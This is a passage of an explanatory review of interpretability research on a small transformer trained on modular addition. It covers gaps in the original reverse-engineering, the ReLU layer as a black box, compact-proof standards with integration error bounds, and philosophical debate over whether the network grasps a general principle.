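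The formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits, but it gives the correct answer the same lead for every pair, so it explains none of the variation in loss between pairs.

### What the original account leaves over

Nanda and colleagues describe most of the main network's components, but each part of the network has something left over:

| Part of the network | What the original account covers | What it leaves over |
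|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Five key frequencies | A sixth large frequency, 31, which the neurons hardly use |
| Attention | The weights of all four heads, as waves | Why heads 1 and 3 cancel each other's variation (weight decay is a guess) |
| Neurons | 433 neurons, as polynomials in the waves of one frequency | 79 neurons without a good single-frequency fit, and up to 15% of the variance in each of the others |
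| ReLU | The waves that go in and the waves that come out | How ReLU turns one into the other |
| Skip connection around the MLP | Its effect on the loss when removed | What it contributes |
| Logits | Five waves in a + b − c | 5% of the variance |

The 79 neurons are about 15% of the layer. The test replaced only the other 433 with polynomials, so its small effect on the loss gives no information about what the 79 do.

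Nanda later acknowledged gaps in the team's understanding but still regarded the network as successfully reverse-engineered. One gap is that if training continues past the main network's 40,000 epochs, the network starts attending significantly to the equals sign around epoch 43,000, having previously ignored it. Nanda noticed this but did not investigate it properly, and analysed the weights from before the change.

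### The ReLU layer as a black box

Yip and colleagues consider the ReLU layer the most serious gap in the explanation, and call it the last black box in these networks. They think Nanda and colleagues found simple descriptions of the layer's inputs and outputs but didn't show how the layer computes the outputs from the inputs.

Yip and colleagues make similar criticisms of two other studies. Zhong and colleagues showed that the MLP doubles the angle of the midpoint, but they did so by running it on every pair, which confirms the result without explaining it. Andrey Gromov gave a formula for networks that square their neurons' inputs. Yip and colleagues say that Gromov showed only that the trained weights were close to single waves, and that a network using a different algorithm could have such weights too.

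Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, distinguish mechanistic explanations from models that only re-describe a phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what they do to each other and how their organisation produces the result. By this standard, the fitted polynomials are closer to a re-description. Each uses nine coefficients to summarise a neuron's 12,769 activations, and would fit those activations equally well whatever process had produced them.

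The numerical-integration account does better. It derives the wave in a + b from the shape of ReLU, and once a neuron's frequency is known, it needs only a phase and a weight for that neuron.

### An idealised algorithm with a lower loss

A faithful description of the main network would have the same loss as the network on the same pairs. The five-wave formula has only about a fifth of the network's loss, but the lower loss does not make it a more accurate description. An answer key that gave the right sum a probability of 1 would have zero loss and explain nothing about how the network adds.

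An idealised algorithm may still be an adequate explanation for some purposes. Millière and Buckner note that an algorithmic explanation deliberately leaves out engineering details to focus on the steps of the computation. Someone who wants to know why the network gets unseen pairs right can ignore small errors that never change an answer. But Yip and colleagues are interested in worst-case guarantees and in detecting anomalous behaviour, and for those purposes the unexplained parts matter.

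Millière and Buckner also describe a more precise test, called causal abstraction. A simple model is a valid abstraction of a network if changing a part of the model has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. For example, for the input 70 + 50, one could replace only the frequency-52 part of 70's embedding with the corresponding part for 71. Under the clock formula, the frequency-52 wave in the logits should then peak at 8, while the other four waves should still peak at 7. In their ablations, Nanda and colleagues deleted components or replaced them with idealised versions. Swapping parts between inputs would test whether the network's steps fit together as they do in the algorithm.

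### Proof length as a measure of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a stricter standard, which judges an explanation by the proof it makes possible. The proof must guarantee something about the network's performance, such as a minimum accuracy, and its length is the amount of computation needed to check it. An explanation is better if it leads to a shorter proof of the same guarantee or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length.

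Two kinds of proof require no understanding of the network. A brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A trivial proof runs nothing and guarantees only that the accuracy is at least zero. An intermediate proof runs the network on some of the inputs and assumes that it fails on the rest, so checking half of the inputs can guarantee an accuracy of at most 50%. A useful explanation has to improve on this trade-off between computation and guaranteed accuracy.

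Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a talk on the same research, divides such a proof into two parts. The first is a general argument that a particular calculation gives a valid bound for any network of the given design. The second is a record of running that calculation on the actual weights, and it makes up most of the proof's length.

The talk's main example is a small transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. With d possible numbers, a brute-force proof has to check d⁴ sequences. The researchers knew that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. From this they worked out which sequences were hardest for the network, so they needed to run only about d³ of them.

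Shorter proofs tend to give weaker guarantees, because worst-case errors multiply from one step to the next. In one calculation from this example, bounding a product of several matrices one matrix at a time gave about 97, while the exact value was about 1.8.

The main network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can find its accuracy by running it on all of them. A compact proof of its accuracy would be useful mainly as a measure of how well people understand the network.

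### Bounding the integration error

Yip and colleagues applied this standard to their constant-attention transformer with P = 59. Running its MLP on all 3,481 pairs takes a number of operations proportional to 3,481 × 512 × 128, or about 228 million. They aimed for a proof that takes a number of operations proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, or about 69,000. A proof with so few operations cannot run the network on every pair, so it has to work from the weights.

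They focused on the claim that the neurons' weighted sum approximates an integral over the phase φ. For each key frequency, they bounded the error of this approximation as follows:

1. Sort the neurons by phase and turn each neuron's weight into the width of a rectangle, so that the rectangles side by side cover the full range of phases.
2. Set the height of each rectangle to the value of the curve at that neuron's phase. The curve is the function whose integral the network approximates.
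3. Limit how far the curve can stray from each rectangle. Its slope is never steeper than 2, so at a distance x from the neuron's phase, it can differ from the rectangle's height by at most 2x.
4. Add up these limits over all the rectangles.
5. Add a further term for the neurons whose output phase is not exactly twice their input phase.

The slope limit is the same for every a, b and c, so one pass through the neurons gives a bound that covers every pair and every candidate answer. Because the curve repeats every half turn, folding the two halves of the circle together makes the rectangles narrower and tightens the bound. At frequency 12, this lowered the bound from about 0.86 to 0.70.

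The table gives the errors as fractions of the integral's average size. A bound of 1 or more would not show that the approximation is better than replacing the integral with zero.

| | k = 12 | k = 18 | k = 21 | k = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, found by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Bound proved from the weights | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Error from replacing the integral with zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

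All four bounds are below 1, so the explanation captures something real about how the weights fit together. But the bounds are 11 to 16 times as large as the actual errors, because the method assumes that the curve is at its steepest everywhere and that all the errors add up, whereas many of them cancel in the real network.

Unevenly spaced phases and unequal weights also make the bounds worse. By a rough calculation, about 116 equally weighted neurons with evenly spaced phases would have a bound of 0.10 at frequency 12. The actual bound is 0.70. The inexact output phases contribute about 0.16 of that, and uneven spacing and weights account for most of the rest.

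The method also worked on other networks. Yip and colleagues looked at the 295 combinations of network and key frequency with small measured integration errors. The median bound was 47% of the integral's average size, and 99% of the bounds were below 100%.

### What the bound does not cover

Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into |x|/2 and x/2, and bounded the integration error only for |x|/2. The x/2 half integrates to zero, so an error relative to its integral would be meaningless. They note that a simple table can store this half's contribution instead, because it is one function of a plus the same function of b. When they applied the method to ReLU without splitting it, the bound at frequency 12 rose to about 1.3, which is too large to be informative. The other three bounds were between about 0.8 and 0.95.

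The bound also doesn't prove that the network gives the right answers. Suppose that a = b, so no difference factor weakens the waves, and that all four waves have a strength of 1. The right answer's logit is then about 2.1 higher than the next highest. The four bounds allow errors in these two logits that could reduce the gap by about 2.8, enough to make the wrong answer's logit higher. The actual errors could reduce it by only about 0.2.

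A proof about the whole network would also have to account for the skip connection, the constants that the neurons add to their inputs, and the small differences between the real weights and the ideal ones. Yip and colleagues suggest writing every matrix as an ideal part plus noise and bounding the effect of the noise, but they leave this to future work.

Their proof covers networks with constant attention, so it does not apply to the main network, whose attention weights vary with a and b. The main network also has only 44 neurons at frequency 14. If their phases and weights were as uneven as those at frequency 12 in the P = 59 network, the same method would give a bound of about 1.4, without counting any errors in the output phases. The main network's larger groups of neurons would be easier to bound.

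### Secondary frequencies and the remaining mismatch

The integral alone predicts logits with the pizza pattern. But when Yip and colleagues fitted their network's logits, the plain clock formula explained 98% of the variance, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. This was surprising because constant attention cannot multiply a and b.

Splitting ReLU helped them find the reason:

| Logits | Pizza formula | Clock formula |
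|---|---|---|
| From the whole network | 86% | 98% |
| From the absolute-value half of ReLU | 99% | 85% |

The absolute-value half therefore behaves almost exactly as the integral predicts. The mismatch comes from the linear half, which passes on each neuron's secondary frequency. This is a smaller wave at twice the main frequency that compensates when the main signal is weak. By a rough calculation, the linear half would have to cancel about 80% of the difference factor's main wave in a − b for the clock formula to explain 98% of the logits.

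According to Yip and colleagues, the network would still work with only the absolute-value half, so the secondary frequency improves the method but is not essential. They also looked for similar patterns in the neurons' weaker frequencies. Among the third-largest frequencies, they found a clear relationship between phases in only one special case, where three times one key frequency equalled twice another. They found no pattern in the fourth-largest.

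The clock formula fits the logits of this constant-attention network even better than those of the main network (95%), which confirms that the logits alone cannot show how a network adds.

### Whether the network grasps a principle

Some philosophers see the modular-addition network as evidence that neural networks can do more than memorise. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding in language models: forming concepts, connecting facts about the world, and finding a principle that unifies many facts. They write that the modular-addition circuit "strikingly displays the hallmarks of principled understanding", the third kind. The network replaces a long list of memorised sums with one procedure that uses true facts about angles and works for sums outside the training set.

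They also describe the network's understanding as "crystallized", meaning that it stays fixed once training ends and the network cannot work out new principles for new kinds of problems. The embedding has one column for each of the 113 residues, so the network cannot accept any other number as input or add with a different modulus.

Beckmann and Queloz describe the angle-addition formulas as a pattern of multiplications and additions that the network can encode directly in its MLP weights. But the multiplications need a non-linear step, which weights alone cannot supply. Beckmann and Queloz do not discuss this step, which Yip and colleagues see as a problem. Correcting the description does not undermine Beckmann and Queloz's main argument, because a network that averages points and doubles the angle also uses one procedure for every sum.

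Millière and Buckner draw the more modest conclusion that transformers can learn "general, rule-like algorithms". They argue that the early phase of training fits the view of language models as giant lookup tables of memorised inputs and outputs, but that the later phases are evidence against it. One example is enough to show that such learning is possible, even with 5% of the logits unexplained. The example doesn't settle whether large language models learn such rules, since, as they note, small research models can differ from them in design, data and training objective.

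The criticism by Yip and colleagues is compatible with both readings. Researchers can show that a network follows a general rule without knowing how its neurons carry it out. This gap in understanding matters more to someone who needs a guarantee about a network with too many possible inputs to test, because an unexplained layer could behave differently on untested inputs.
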